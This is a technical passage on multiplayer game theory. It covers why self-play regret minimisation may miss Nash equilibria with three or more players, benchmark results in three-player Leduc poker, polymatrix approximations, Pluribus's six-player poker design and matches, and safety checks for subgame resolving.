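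Suppose players 1 and 2 both showed heads in half of the training rounds and both showed tails in the other half, while player 3 always passed. Nobody has any regret, so this record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Player 3 would have lost a point in every round by betting, and the coins made no difference to players 1 and 2 because player 3 passed.

If each player uses their average strategy, players 1 and 2 each show heads half the time, but independently, so their coins differ in half of the games.

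| Player 3's choice | Payoff against the correlated play | Payoff against the separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 0 |
| Bet | −1 | ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 |

Player 3's average strategy is still to pass, although betting now earns half a point. The average strategies have a Nash gap of 0.5, even though every player's regret was zero. In *When Are We Near Nash?*, Li and Huang (2026) construct a similar three-player game with the same gap.

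In the two-player argument, a fixed strategy's average result against the opponent's past strategies equalled its result against the average of those strategies. With two opponents, the result depends on the product of their probabilities, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Two heads came up in half of the training rounds, but multiplying the average probabilities of heads gives a quarter.

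The coin game shows what the guarantee allows, but an algorithm won't necessarily end up there. Regret matching reaches a Nash equilibrium in this game when it starts from uniform strategies. Player 3 learns to bet, and players 1 and 2 keep showing heads and tails equally often because neither can do better alone.

Two-player games that are not zero-sum can have a related problem. MacQueen and Wright give this example, with the row player's payoff first:

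| | Column plays *a* | Column plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays *a* | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Row plays *b* | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

If the players choose *a* together half the time and *b* together the other half, each averages 0.5 and neither can gain by deviating. If they randomise separately, they choose different actions half the time and each averages −0.25. The row player could then gain 0.25 by always choosing *a*. Separate averaging lowers the players' payoffs in this game, while in the coin game it makes a deviation more profitable.

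### Three-player Leduc poker from 2010 to 2026

Early results suggested that this was a real problem in poker. Abou Risk and Szafron found that CFR's average strategies in three-player Leduc had a Nash gap of 0.130. Ten years later, Ganzfried still wrote that CFR comes close to equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker but fails to converge in three-player Leduc.

MacQueen and Wright repeated the experiment and got a much smaller gap. They used CFR and CFR⁺, a variant that resets negative regret totals to zero after every round and gives later rounds more weight in the average. The gap never exceeded 0.017 in 30 runs of CFR with 10,000 rounds each, or 0.013 in 900 runs of CFR⁺ with 1,000 rounds each.

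Two later studies reduced it further. Sychrovský, Solinas and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to improve a variant of CFR in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*. Li and Huang ran twelve existing variants for 65,536 rounds.

| Study | Method | Nash gap in three-player Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| Abou Risk and Szafron | CFR | 0.130 |
| MacQueen and Wright | CFR | at most 0.017 |
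| MacQueen and Wright | CFR⁺ | at most 0.013 |
| Sychrovský and colleagues | CFR⁺, players updating in turn | 0.004 |
| Sychrovský and colleagues | with a trained network | 0.001 |
| Li and Huang | PDCFR⁺ | 0.0000012 |

A gap of 0.130 chips would let some player win an extra 13 chips per hundred hands. At the last gap in the table, the best deviation earns one extra chip about every 850,000 hands.

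The comparison makes sense only if the games and payoff units match. MacQueen and Wright used OpenSpiel's three-player Leduc, which counts payoffs in chips. Li and Huang took their version from Sychrovský and colleagues, and it has 8,600 information sets per player, or 25,800 in total, the same as OpenSpiel's. Li and Huang probably count payoffs in chips too, because their two-player Leduc code gave Nash gaps that matched OpenSpiel's, but they did not run this check with three players.

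The 2010 figure is harder to compare because poker researchers sometimes count in bets instead of chips, though the cards and betting are the same. The smaller bet in Leduc is two chips, so if the 2010 figure is in bets, the gap in chips was at least twice as large and the later improvement was even greater.

The reason for the large gap in 2010 is also unclear. According to MacQueen and Wright, the 2010 run lasted 100 million rounds, ten thousand times as many as their own CFR runs. Li and Huang's code takes about a fifth of a second to pass through the game once, so 100 million complete passes would take more than seven months. The 2010 program therefore probably sampled hands at random, which makes each round faster but the results noisier.

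### What made the gap so small?

Li and Huang's tests show how much two changes to the algorithm contribute. One gives later rounds more weight in the average. The other, prediction, estimates the next round's regrets from the latest ones and adjusts the strategy in advance. The table shows the smallest Nash gap that each combination reached.

| | All rounds count equally | Round *t* has weight *t*² |
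|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 0.00178 | 0.000106 |
| With prediction | 0.000198 | 0.0000055 |

Weighting alone shrinks the gap by a factor of about 17, prediction alone by a factor of 9, and the two together by a factor of more than 300. PDCFR⁺, the most accurate method, also shrinks old regret totals in every round and gives round *t* a weight of *t*<sup>5</sup>.

The weights help partly because they discount the poor strategies from early rounds. They may also reduce the error from averaging each player's strategies separately. If the players' strategies barely change during the heavily weighted rounds, averaging has little correlation to destroy. Li and Huang found this in HS-PCFR⁺, which puts almost all the weight on the last rounds. Its averaging error was close to zero, and its Nash gap was 0.0000022.

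The order of updates also matters. In alternating updates, each player changes strategy after seeing the changes earlier players just made. Sychrovský and colleagues found that methods with alternating updates came four to six times closer to equilibrium than methods that updated all players at once. Without alternation, the smallest gap to equilibrium they got from an untrained method was 0.027.

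Li and Huang ran each method once, from one starting point, so their results don't show how often each would do this well. MacQueen and Wright's 930 runs started from slightly different random regrets, and all ended near an equilibrium, though with much less precision. These findings don't contradict the hardness results for computing equilibria, which concern the worst games of each size.

### Games that split into pairs

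MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation for why separate averaging does so little harm in poker. Their explanation starts with polymatrix games, in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, called pairwise games. Each player must use the same strategy in all of them.

In a polymatrix game, correlation between two opponents doesn't affect what a fixed strategy earns, because the player faces each opponent in a separate game. Let *s̄* be the profile of average strategies and *u*<sub>*ij*</sub> player *i*'s payoff from the game against player *j*. Then

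$$u_i(x',\bar s_{-i})=\sum_j u_{ij}(x',\bar s_j)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[u_i(x',s_{-i})\big]\le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[u_i(s)\big]+\varepsilon$$

The coin game fails at the first step because player 3's result depends on whether the other two players' coins match. Adding a payoff for player 1's coin to a payoff for player 2's coin cannot reproduce this dependence.

If the payoffs of all *n* players also add up to a constant *c*, the rest of the argument works as it does with two players. Adding the inequalities shows that the players' best responses to the averages earn at most *c* + *nε* in total. The average strategies themselves earn exactly *c* in total, so

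$$\sum_i\Big[\max_{x'}u_i(x',\bar s_{-i})-u_i(\bar s)\Big]\le n\varepsilon$$

No gain can be negative, so none exceeds *nε*. Low regret therefore leads to a Nash equilibrium in constant-sum polymatrix games. With *n* = 2, this is the earlier two-player result.

A Nash equilibrium in such a game can still be dangerous, as the Offense-Defense game showed. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a stability condition. A profile is *γ*-stable if no player could gain more than *γ* in any single pairwise game by changing strategy in that game. The bad equilibrium of Offense-Defense isn't stable in this sense, because each attacker would do better in the pairwise game against the relaxing player by attacking.

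The condition limits how much a player can lose to the others. Each pairwise game is constant-sum, so the player loses whatever the opponent gains. If no opponent can gain more than *γ* in its pairwise game, the *n* − 1 opponents can together lower the player's payoff by at most (*n* − 1)*γ*.

Few real games split exactly into pairs, so the theory also allows an approximation. Suppose that a constant-sum polymatrix game gives every player nearly the same payoff as the real game, with an error of at most *δ*. The error can count against the player twice, once in the original payoff and once in the payoff after the others change. The player's vulnerability is then at most

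$$(n-1)\gamma+2\delta$$

### Only the strategies that players use

If the opponents also learned by self-play, the approximation only has to be good for the strategies that self-play produces.

MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a small card game named Bad Card. A dealer gives one of three players a bad card and the other two good cards. The player with the bad card can fold or call. If that player calls, each of the others folds or calls, and those who call share the pot. The player with the bad card wins only if both others fold.

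This game doesn't split into pairs, because the result for the bad card depends on both opponents at once. But folding a good card is always a mistake, which a program with low regret learns to avoid. Once nobody folds a good card, the remaining game splits into pairs exactly.

The researchers then looked for a similar effect in three-player Leduc. They divided their 900 CFR⁺ profiles into 30 sets of 30. Combining the strategies in one set gives 27,000 possible matches. For each set, a program fitted a constant-sum polymatrix game by repeating two steps.

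1. Find the best response to every strategy in each pairwise game.
2. Adjust the payoffs of the pairwise games to match the real game more closely and to reduce what those best responses gain.

The fit was close, with *δ* averaging 0.009 chips and *γ* averaging 0.004. For three players the bound is 2*γ* + 2*δ*, so strategies in a typical set could lose at most about 0.026 chips per hand against opponents from other runs in the set. The researchers also computed the largest actual loss in each set. The bound was on average 2.5 times as large, which suggests that those losses were around a hundredth of a chip.

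This is good evidence that separate runs of CFR⁺ produce compatible strategies in this game, but much weaker evidence about how those strategies would do against other opponents. All 900 runs used the same algorithm and started from nearly the same point, and the program fitted each polymatrix game to the same strategies that the researchers then tested. The runs differed noticeably in how they played, but the set with the most varied strategies also had the largest losses. Opponents who collude, or who learned in another way, might cause larger losses.

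MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of multiplayer Texas hold'em also stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into stable pairs, but the game is too large for them to check this.

### When separate runs cannot cooperate

For contrast, they tested a tiny cooperative game based on Hanabi. The game deals hand A or hand B, which only player 1 sees. Player 1 then sends one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 each choose an action. Everyone gets one point if both actions match the hand, and zero otherwise.

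Either signal can stand for either hand, as long as the players agree. In 30 training runs of CFR, each lasting 10,000 rounds, some runs settled on one convention and some on the other. A player's score fell from 1 point to 0 when it joined partners from a run with the opposite convention, so the vulnerability was about 1.

The fitting method gave *δ* = 0.5 and *γ* close to zero, so the bound was also 1. It had set every payoff to 0.5, the midpoint between winning and losing, which means it found no useful way to split the game into pairs.

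The two experiments agree with the theory, but two games are not enough to establish that nearness to a polymatrix game separates safe games from unsafe ones. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on vulnerability, which may be loose, so a high bound doesn't show that a game is unsafe.

### Estimating the Nash gap during training

In most games, nobody can know in advance whether self-play will end near an equilibrium. Li and Huang therefore derive a limit on the Nash gap, which they call a certificate, from totals that a program can keep while it trains. For each player *i*, the best-response gain is at most

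$$R_i+\Delta_i+L_i$$

The terms correspond to the ways in which a coarse correlated equilibrium can fail:

- *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the player's average regret.
- Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is how much the player's payoff falls when everyone uses their average strategy separately. It is negative if the payoff rises.
- *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the largest amount by which separating the opponents' strategies can raise the payoff of any fixed strategy.

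The two examples from the start of this section show how it works.

| Game and player | *R* | Δ | *L* | Certificate | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players choosing *a* or *b*, row player | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coin game, player 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With two players who update at the same time, *L* is always zero and the formula gives the exact gain. (In practice the program uses an upper estimate of regret that is never negative, which would give 0.75 for the row player.) With three players, the formula can overestimate the gain. In the coin game, *R* is largest for passing, but *L* is largest for betting, where the payoff rises from −1 to 0.5. The formula adds the two maximums even though no single strategy achieves both.

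In three-player Leduc, the certificate at the end of training was between 1.3 and 8.2 times the true gap, depending on the method. HS-PCFR⁺ had the lowest certificate of the twelve methods, at 0.0000028. PDCFR⁺ had a slightly higher certificate but a smaller true gap, so choosing the strategy with the lowest certificate would have given one almost as good as the best available.

### Should a study report its best checkpoint?

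Li and Huang developed the certificate partly in response to how Sychrovský and colleagues scored their solver. A run produces a new average strategy every round, and the Nash gap doesn't always fall. In Li and Huang's tests, the gap for one standard method routinely reached its lowest point and then rose to about ten times that level. Sychrovský and colleagues computed the exact gap at about 19 points in each run and reported the lowest value.

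The criticism is that this score depends on the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the number of exact evaluations, as well as on the learning algorithm. The study didn't report the rule or the number with its results. Someone who ran the same algorithm but kept the final strategy could get a worse strategy.

Sychrovský and colleagues' solver is a variant of CFR with prediction. Ordinary prediction aims to lower regret, which doesn't necessarily bring the players closer to a Nash equilibrium. The researchers instead trained a neural network to adjust the predictions so that the average strategies have a small Nash gap. They call this meta-learning because the network learns how another algorithm should learn. Such networks usually train on many related games, but the researchers trained theirs on three-player Leduc alone. They argue that training on a single game is worthwhile when ordinary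 CFR isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in that game.

Their main test used a family of two-player Leduc games in which players who tie get back less than half of what they bet, which makes the games non-zero-sum. The trained solver reached a gap of 0.00001 in 96% of these games, while the same method without the network did so in 16%.

Li and Huang then ran sixteen training-free methods on 64 games from the same family and used the certificate to choose one strategy per game. This solved 57 of the 64 games, or 89%. On two further sets of 64 games, it solved 59 and 57. Computing the exact gap at every checkpoint would have solved the same number in each set.

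The trained solver therefore still scores higher on the two-player games, although the two studies used different games from the family. In three-player Leduc, PDCFR⁺ does better, with a gap of about 0.000001 compared with 0.001 for the trained solver.

Both comparisons are uncertain because Sychrovský and colleagues released no code, and Li and Huang could not reproduce the published results for the version without the network. In their closest attempt, that version reached a gap of 0.0001 in 77% of games, compared with the reported 48%, but never reached 0.00001.

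Li and Huang are right that a study should state how it chose the strategy it reports, but their own results suggest that the choice often matters little. The sixteen methods together solved 56 of the first 64 games when they kept the final strategy, and 57 when they used the best checkpoint. For a group of seven methods, the counts were 50 and 54.

The certificate also doesn't save time in games this small. Keeping the necessary totals made a run about 28% longer, while computing the exact gap at all 128 checkpoints took only about 0.02 seconds. The certificate is mainly useful for showing how much of the error could come from regret and how much from averaging.

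### Algorithms that a language model discovered

VAD-CFR, the algorithm that Li and colleagues found by having a language model rewrite CFR, ranked in the top three on all 18 games they tested, including the three multiplayer ones. It had much lower best-response gains than every other method in three-player Kuhn poker. But it was tuned partly on that game, so three-player Leduc and four-player Kuhn are better tests.

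In three-player Leduc, VAD-CFR brought the average gain per player below 0.001 within 1,000 rounds, while most of the other algorithms tested levelled off above that. With three players, the largest gain is at most three times the average, so the Nash gap was below 0.003. In MacQueen and Wright's runs, CFR⁺ had gaps of up to 0.013 after 1,000 rounds.

Li and colleagues found that three parts of the code account for most of its performance on games outside the tuning set:

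- **A late start.** The algorithm leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy. Without this delay, the typical gain on the other games was about 100 times larger.
- **Quick forgetting.** Each round erases between half and two thirds of any negative regret total, so an action that did badly early on can soon return.
- **Prediction.** The algorithm adjusts its strategy to the regrets it expects next, as the predictive methods in Li and Huang's study do.

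The researchers kept only these parts in a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR. It did noticeably better than the original in three-player Leduc and had a lower gain than any of the established methods on 14 of the 18 games.

The late start fits Li and Huang's finding that early rounds should count for little. But 500 rounds is half the length of the runs, so a longer run might need a different delay. Twelve of the fourteen games outside the tuning set have only two players, so the evidence for each part comes mostly from two-player games.

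A second search improved PSRO, which builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly adding best responses. The language model rewrote the rule for mixing the strategies in the collection. One established rule computes a Nash equilibrium of the collection by linear programming, which works only for two-player games. The new version, SHOR-PSRO, also works with more players. It brought the average gain in three-player Kuhn below 0.001 sooner than the established rules did, and it did at least as well as the best of them in three-player Leduc.

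Li and colleagues report only one run of the search for each type of algorithm, and they have no proof that the new algorithms converge. The three multiplayer games are all small poker games, in which ordinary self-play already comes close to an equilibrium. The results don't show how the new algorithms would do in a game like the toy version of Hanabi. In that game, each run finds an equilibrium that works perfectly until players from different runs meet, and a low best-response gain would not reveal this problem.

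## How did a program win at six-player poker without a guarantee?

Pluribus beat professional players at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. It combined self-play with search during the game (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). Neither method has a guarantee when there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm doubted that even an exact equilibrium would be a wise goal, because each player might choose a different one. They aimed instead for a program that consistently beat strong humans.

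In this version of the game, each player starts every hand with $10,000 and receives two private cards. Two players must make opening bets of $50 and $100, called the small and big blinds. Each hand has up to four betting rounds, and the dealer turns up three public cards before the second round and one more before each of the last two. "No-limit" means a player may bet everything they have.

### A coarse strategy for the whole game

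Brown and Sandholm first computed a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game. No-limit hold'em is far too large to compute one directly, so they used a simplified version of the game, an approach known as abstraction. They allowed between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision, since betting $201 is much the same as betting $200. They also grouped similar combinations of cards, reducing the roughly 2.4 billion strategically different combinations a player can face in the last betting round to 200 groups.

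Pluribus learned this smaller game by self-play, starting from random play. It used a form of CFR that samples hands instead of going through the whole game tree. To save time, it usually skipped actions that had done very badly so far. Skipping them helps especially with six players, because good players fold most hands early, so much of the tree hardly matters.

The program also developed its own poker strategy, which only partly matched expert advice. It tried "limping" (entering a hand by calling the big blind) and mostly gave it up, as human experts recommend. But it often used the "donk bet" (opening a round with a bet after ending the previous one with a call), which experts usually consider a mistake.

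Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. During play, Pluribus needed two processors and less than 128 gigabytes of memory. By comparison, AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

### Search during a hand

Pluribus relies on the blueprint mainly in the first betting round. In later rounds, it always recomputes its strategy for the current situation, distinguishing more finely between cards.

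A chess program can look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of each position where its search stops. This method fails when information is hidden. Suppose a program secretly chooses first in rock-paper-scissors, and its search stops there, assuming the second player will choose uniformly at random. Every choice then has an estimated value of zero, so the program might always play rock, and an opponent could respond by always playing paper.

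Pluribus therefore lets every player still in the hand choose among four ways of continuing past the point where the search stops. One is the blueprint, and each of the other three is a version of it that gives folding, calling or raising five times its usual weight. An unbalanced strategy scores badly because opponents can switch to a continuation that exploits it. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) had introduced a two-player form of this idea, and a program using it on a four-core processor beat two earlier top poker programs.

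Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, call stopping the search before the end of the hand the most important improvement behind six-player play. They estimate that it cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. In the first round, the search stops at the end of the round. In the second round, if more than two players have entered it, the search stops at the start of the third round or after the second raise, whichever comes first. All other searches continue to the end of the hand.

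Pluribus must also estimate which cards the others hold. There are 1,326 possible pairs, all equally likely at first. Pluribus updates these probabilities by assuming that its opponents have played as it would have in their seats. It then computes a strategy for every hand it might hold, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

Researchers call this kind of search "unsafe" because its assumption about opponents can be wrong. It can produce strategies that are easy to exploit, even with two players. Brown and Sandholm chose it because safe methods tend to do worse in actual matches. In six-player poker, unsafe search is also about four times faster, since it can ignore hands that a player would already have folded. To reduce the risk, Pluribus starts each search from the beginning of the current betting round, which allows for the possibility that opponents may have deviated from its expectations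 since then.

### Two matches of 10,000 hands

All the human players had won more than a million dollars at poker. In the first match, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. The professionals used fixed aliases, so they could study each other's habits, and shared $50,000 according to their results. In the second match, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program.

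Luck has a large effect on poker results, so the researchers used a correction called AIVAT. Whenever the probabilities of a random event are known, as with the deal or Pluribus's own random choices, AIVAT estimates how lucky the outcome was and subtracts that estimate from the score. The corrections average zero, so they don't bias the score even if the estimates are poor. They reduce the variance about ninefold, which makes 10,000 hands as informative as roughly 90,000 uncorrected ones.

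| Match | Hands | Pluribus's advantage per hand | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | $4.77 | $2.50 | 0.028 |
| Five copies against one professional | 10,000 | $3.27 | $1.49 | 0.014 |
| of which against Elias | 5,000 | $4.02 | $2.19 | 0.033 |
| of which against Ferguson | 5,000 | $2.52 | $2.02 | 0.106 |

The amounts are in game money. Facebook's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* puts the first result at about $1,000 an hour and says professionals consider this a decisive margin.

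The margin is large but uncertain. A two-sided 95% interval for the first match runs from a loss of 13 cents per hand to a win of $9.67. The players played 13 more hands than planned, and including those would have raised the average by 32 cents. But Pluribus came out ahead in both matches, so luck is a much less likely explanation than it would be for either match alone.

The first match better tests whether the program can cope with unfamiliar players. In the second, the human was the only outsider among five identical programs, which can itself be a disadvantage, as results with the DORA programs in Diplomacy showed.

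### What the matches did not test

Neither match tested collusion. The organisers asked the professionals not to collude, which the rules of poker already forbid. The copies of Pluribus could not collude deliberately because they did not know who their opponents were. The matches therefore provide no evidence about the main danger of adding a third player, which is that two opponents may change their strategies in ways that hurt the program.

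The matches only partly tested whether the professionals could adapt to Pluribus. Pluribus does not adjust to its opponents, so the professionals could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. Its results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that they found none. But the professionals played fewer than 4,000 hands each on average, and they didn't learn their luck-corrected results until the end.

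A program trained to attack Pluribus would have been a harder test. Such a program was a harder test for DORA in two-player Diplomacy. Brown and Sandholm point out that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 programs once they had more experience against them. The researchers published pseudocode for Pluribus but kept its code private because people play poker for money. Keeping the code private makes an independent attack harder.

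In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown called six-player poker "the final milestone" and planned to move on to other games. It was still unclear why the method had worked. One possible reason is that poker may nearly split into pairwise games, as MacQueen and Wright later conjectured. Another is that most players fold early. Once only two remain, the folded players' losses are fixed and the rest of the hand is a two-player constant-sum game, although estimates of hidden cards still depend on earlier play.

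### Why resolving can be safe with two players

Recomputing part of a blueprint during play is called subgame resolving. With two players, it can come with a guarantee. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin game.

Player 1 secretly sees whether a coin landed heads or tails, then either sells it or plays. Selling earns player 1 $0.50 if the coin landed heads and costs $0.50 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses the side, winning a dollar from player 1 if right and losing one if wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit and lose a dollar.

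In the blueprint, player 1 plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits a quarter of the time. Player 1's best response to this strategy is to sell every heads and play every tails, which earns $0.50 on average.

Unsafe resolving assumes that player 1 has followed the blueprint. Under that assumption, heads is more likely than tails when player 1 plays, so player 2 should always guess heads. But player 1 can then earn $0.75 on average by selling whenever the coin lands heads and playing whenever it lands tails, so the search has made player 2 easier to exploit.

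Safe resolving adds an option to the search: Player 1, who knows how the coin landed, can decline to enter the subgame. If Player 1 declines, they receive what the best response to the blueprint would have earned there, which is zero with heads and $0.50 with tails. Player 2 must find a strategy that never makes entering better for Player 1 than declining.

Suppose player 2 never forfeits and guesses heads with probability *q*. Entering then earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2*q* with heads and 2*q* − 1 with tails. The heads average must be at most zero and the tails average at most 0.5, so *q* must be between one half and three quarters. Against any such strategy, player 1 can average at most *q* − 0.25 in the whole game. This limit is between $0.25 and $0.50, so it is never more than player 1 can average against the blueprint.

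The general proof follows the same reasoning. Player 2 changes its strategy only inside the subgame, where player 1 cannot earn more than before, whatever private information player 1 has. Player 1's best response to the whole strategy therefore earns no more than before. In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1's best-response earnings are also player 2's worst-case loss, so the strategy's exploitability cannot rise.

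A safe solution isn't necessarily optimal. Guessing heads a quarter of the time would limit player 1 to zero in the whole game, but the rule excludes it because entering with heads would then earn more than zero. The blueprint also satisfies the rule, even with its pointless forfeits. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that choosing carefully among the permitted solutions can reduce exploitability by more than half.

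### How a third player breaks the proof

Li and Huang use a game to show the problem. Players 1 and 2 move at the same time, and player 3 makes no decision. Player 1 chooses an old or a new action, and player 2 stays or dodges.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Old action | stays or dodges | 0, 0, 0 |
| New action | stays | 0, −1, 1 |
| New action | dodges | −1, 0, 1 |

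In the blueprint, player 1 uses the old action and player 2 stays, and no player can gain by changing only their own action. Player 1's search then switches to the new action, which doesn't lower player 1's payoff as long as player 2 stays. This switch moves a point from player 2 to player 3.

The two-player safeguard only limits what an opponent can earn. Player 2's best reply is now to dodge, which earns zero, the same as under the blueprint, so the limit on player 2 is met. But the Nash gap has risen from 0 to 1, because player 2 can gain a point by dodging. If player 2 does so, player 1 loses a point. With two players, the resolver cannot lose more unless the opponent earns more. Here player 1's loss goes to player 3, so only a check on player 3's earnings would detect it.

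The safeguard has another problem with three players. A search starts by drawing hidden cards at random. To value an opponent's options correctly, the search must base the draw on how likely chance and everyone except that opponent were to reach this point. These probabilities differ between opponents, so no single draw is right for all of them. In a test on three-player Kuhn poker, the standard safeguard computed possible gains of 0.46 and 0.74 at two information sets even though the resolver had changed nothing.

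### Four ways the Nash gap can rise

In November 2026, Li and Huang proved a limit on how much resolving can raise the Nash gap with any number of players. Let *σ*<sup>0</sup> be the blueprint profile, and let *σ*<sup>1</sup> be the same profile after player *i* has changed strategy inside a subgame *S*. Then

$$\text{Gap}(\sigma^1)\;\le\;\text{Gap}(\sigma^0)+A_i^S+\sum_q M_q+\Theta+\varepsilon_i$$

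where the sum covers all of player *i*'s opponents. Each term corresponds to a way in which the gap can rise.

- *A*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*S*</sup> is the unused gain, meaning how much player *i* could gain by changing only its play inside the subgame. Suppose player 2 can end a zero-sum game and win a point, or continue and let player 1 choose between a draw and winning a point. In the blueprint, player 2 continues and player 1 chooses the draw, so each could gain one point by changing. If player 1 starts taking the point, player 2 could gain two by ending the game, and the gap rises from 1 to 2.
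- *M*<sub>*q*</sub> is how much more opponent *q* could earn in the subgame than under the blueprint. The program adds this up over the opponent's information sets, weighted by how likely chance and the other players are to lead there. In the dodging game, it is 1 for player 3 and 0 for player 2.
- Θ limits how much the change can alter the total of all payoffs. It matters if player *i* can destroy a point of someone else's at no cost. It is zero in constant-sum games, including poker unless the house takes a share of the pot.
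- *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is the search error, the part of the unused gain that the new strategy fails to collect. If a search replaces a good action with a worse one, the error is the payoff lost.

The first example doesn't contradict the two-player guarantee, even though it has only two players. The guarantee concerns how much player 1 can lose, which doesn't change. The Nash gap also counts how much player 2 could gain by changing strategy.

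In the proof, a player's best-response gain can rise because the best response earns more or because the current strategy earns less. Player *i*'s best response earns the same as before, because nobody else has changed strategy. An opponent *q*'s best response earns at most *M*<sub>*q*</sub> more, and *q*'s current strategy may also earn less. If the total payoff is constant, the other players together gained whatever *q* lost. Player *i* gained *A*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*S*</sup> − *ε*<sub>*i*</sub>, and every other opponent gained at most its own *M*. Adding these amounts gives the limit, and Θ allows for a total that isn't constant.

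The theorem lets a program check the new strategy after a search and keep the blueprint if the possible rise is too large, but it doesn't make the search safe in advance.

### Tests in small poker games

Li and Huang tested a tighter version of this check, which also uses each player's best-response gain under the blueprint. They used three-player Kuhn poker and a smaller version of three-player Leduc poker, with six cards instead of eight and 1,134 information sets. The blueprints ranged from good to deliberately poor.

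The researchers compared three ways of resolving. The first plays a best response to opponents who follow the blueprint, the second uses the standard two-player safeguard, and the third uses the same safeguard but draws the hidden cards according to how all players would have acted so far, as Pluribus does. They counted a change as harmful if it raised the Nash gap by more than 0.02 antes.

| Game | Resolving method | Harmful changes | Changes the check accepted | Resolver's average gain, in antes |
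|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response | 80% | 5% | 0.0164 |
| Kuhn | Standard safeguard | 29% | 41% | 0.0082 |
| Kuhn | Pluribus-style draw | 20% | 43% | 0.0087 |
| Leduc | Best response | 12% | 80% | 0.0063 |
| Leduc | Standard safeguard | 2% | 86% | 0.0031 |
| Leduc | Pluribus-style draw | 2% | 87% | 0.0034 |

The check accepted no harmful changes, as the theorem guarantees, so the share of harmless changes it accepted is more informative. With the standard safeguard, 71% of the changes in Kuhn poker were harmless, but the check accepted only 41% of all changes, so it rejected about four in ten harmless ones. It did much better in Leduc.

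The tolerance of 0.02 antes matters in Kuhn, where the first player loses about that much per hand in some equilibria. When the researchers allowed no possible rise, none of the Kuhn changes and about half of the Leduc changes passed the check.

A simpler precaution is to move only part of the way to the new strategy. With the standard safeguard in Kuhn, moving a quarter of the way cut the share of harmful changes from 29% to 2%, but it also cut the resolver's average gain to a quarter of its original size.

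The tests with more players used only Kuhn poker and one blueprint for each number of players.

| Players | Harmful, best response | Harmful, standard safeguard | Accepted, standard safeguard | Time to resolve | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.34 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 10 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 5 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
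| 6 | 11 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 171 minutes | 26 seconds |

The times are for the standard safeguard. Each row has too few changes to show whether harm becomes more common with more players, but the table does show that the check adds little time to resolving.

In games this small, computing the exact Nash gap takes about as long as the check, so the check has no real advantage. It should help more when the subgame is a small part of a large game. In a separate test, the researchers kept the subgame the same size while the rest of the game grew. The check continued to take 2 milliseconds, while the time for the exact calculation rose from 2 to 145 milliseconds.

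### Could Pluribus have used this check?

Li and Huang suggest adding the check to systems such as Pluribus, but their theorem doesn't cover all of Pluribus's searches. The check needs each opponent's exact best response down to the end of the game. When three or more players enter the second betting round, Pluribus stops searching before the end of the game and allows each player only four continuations. An opponent's real best response may not be among these four, so *M*<sub>*q*</sub> could be too low. Li and Huang call this the main open problem.

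Pluribus searches to the end of the hand in the last two rounds, even if three or more players remain. But it still groups similar cards in future rounds and considers only a few bet sizes. An exact check would have to consider the real cards and every legal bet, which would take much more computation.

The theorem also covers a change to only one player's strategy at a time and assumes that everyone else follows the blueprint. It can be applied to several changes in a row, but the limits for each change add up. At a table with five copies of Pluribus, all five are searching, and human opponents don't follow the blueprint.

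Even finding a small Nash gap would provide a weaker guarantee than in the two-player case, because a small gap doesn't protect a player when two opponents both change their strategies.

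## Could another goal replace Nash equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium only guarantees that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A program for three or more players could instead prepare for all the others to act together against it. It could also aim for an equilibrium that allows coordination, treat some players as a team, or try to win an equal share.

### Preparing for everyone to gang up

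If we treat all the other players as one opponent who wants the program to lose, the game becomes a two-player zero-sum game and the minimax theorem applies. The program's maximin value is the highest average payoff that it can guarantee, whatever the others do:

$$\max_{x_1}\ \min_{a_2,\dots,a_n} u_1(x_1,a_2,\dots,a_n)$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is the program's strategy and *a*<sub>2</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*</sub> are the others' actions. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008) point out in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* that linear programming finds this value quickly for a game written out as a table.

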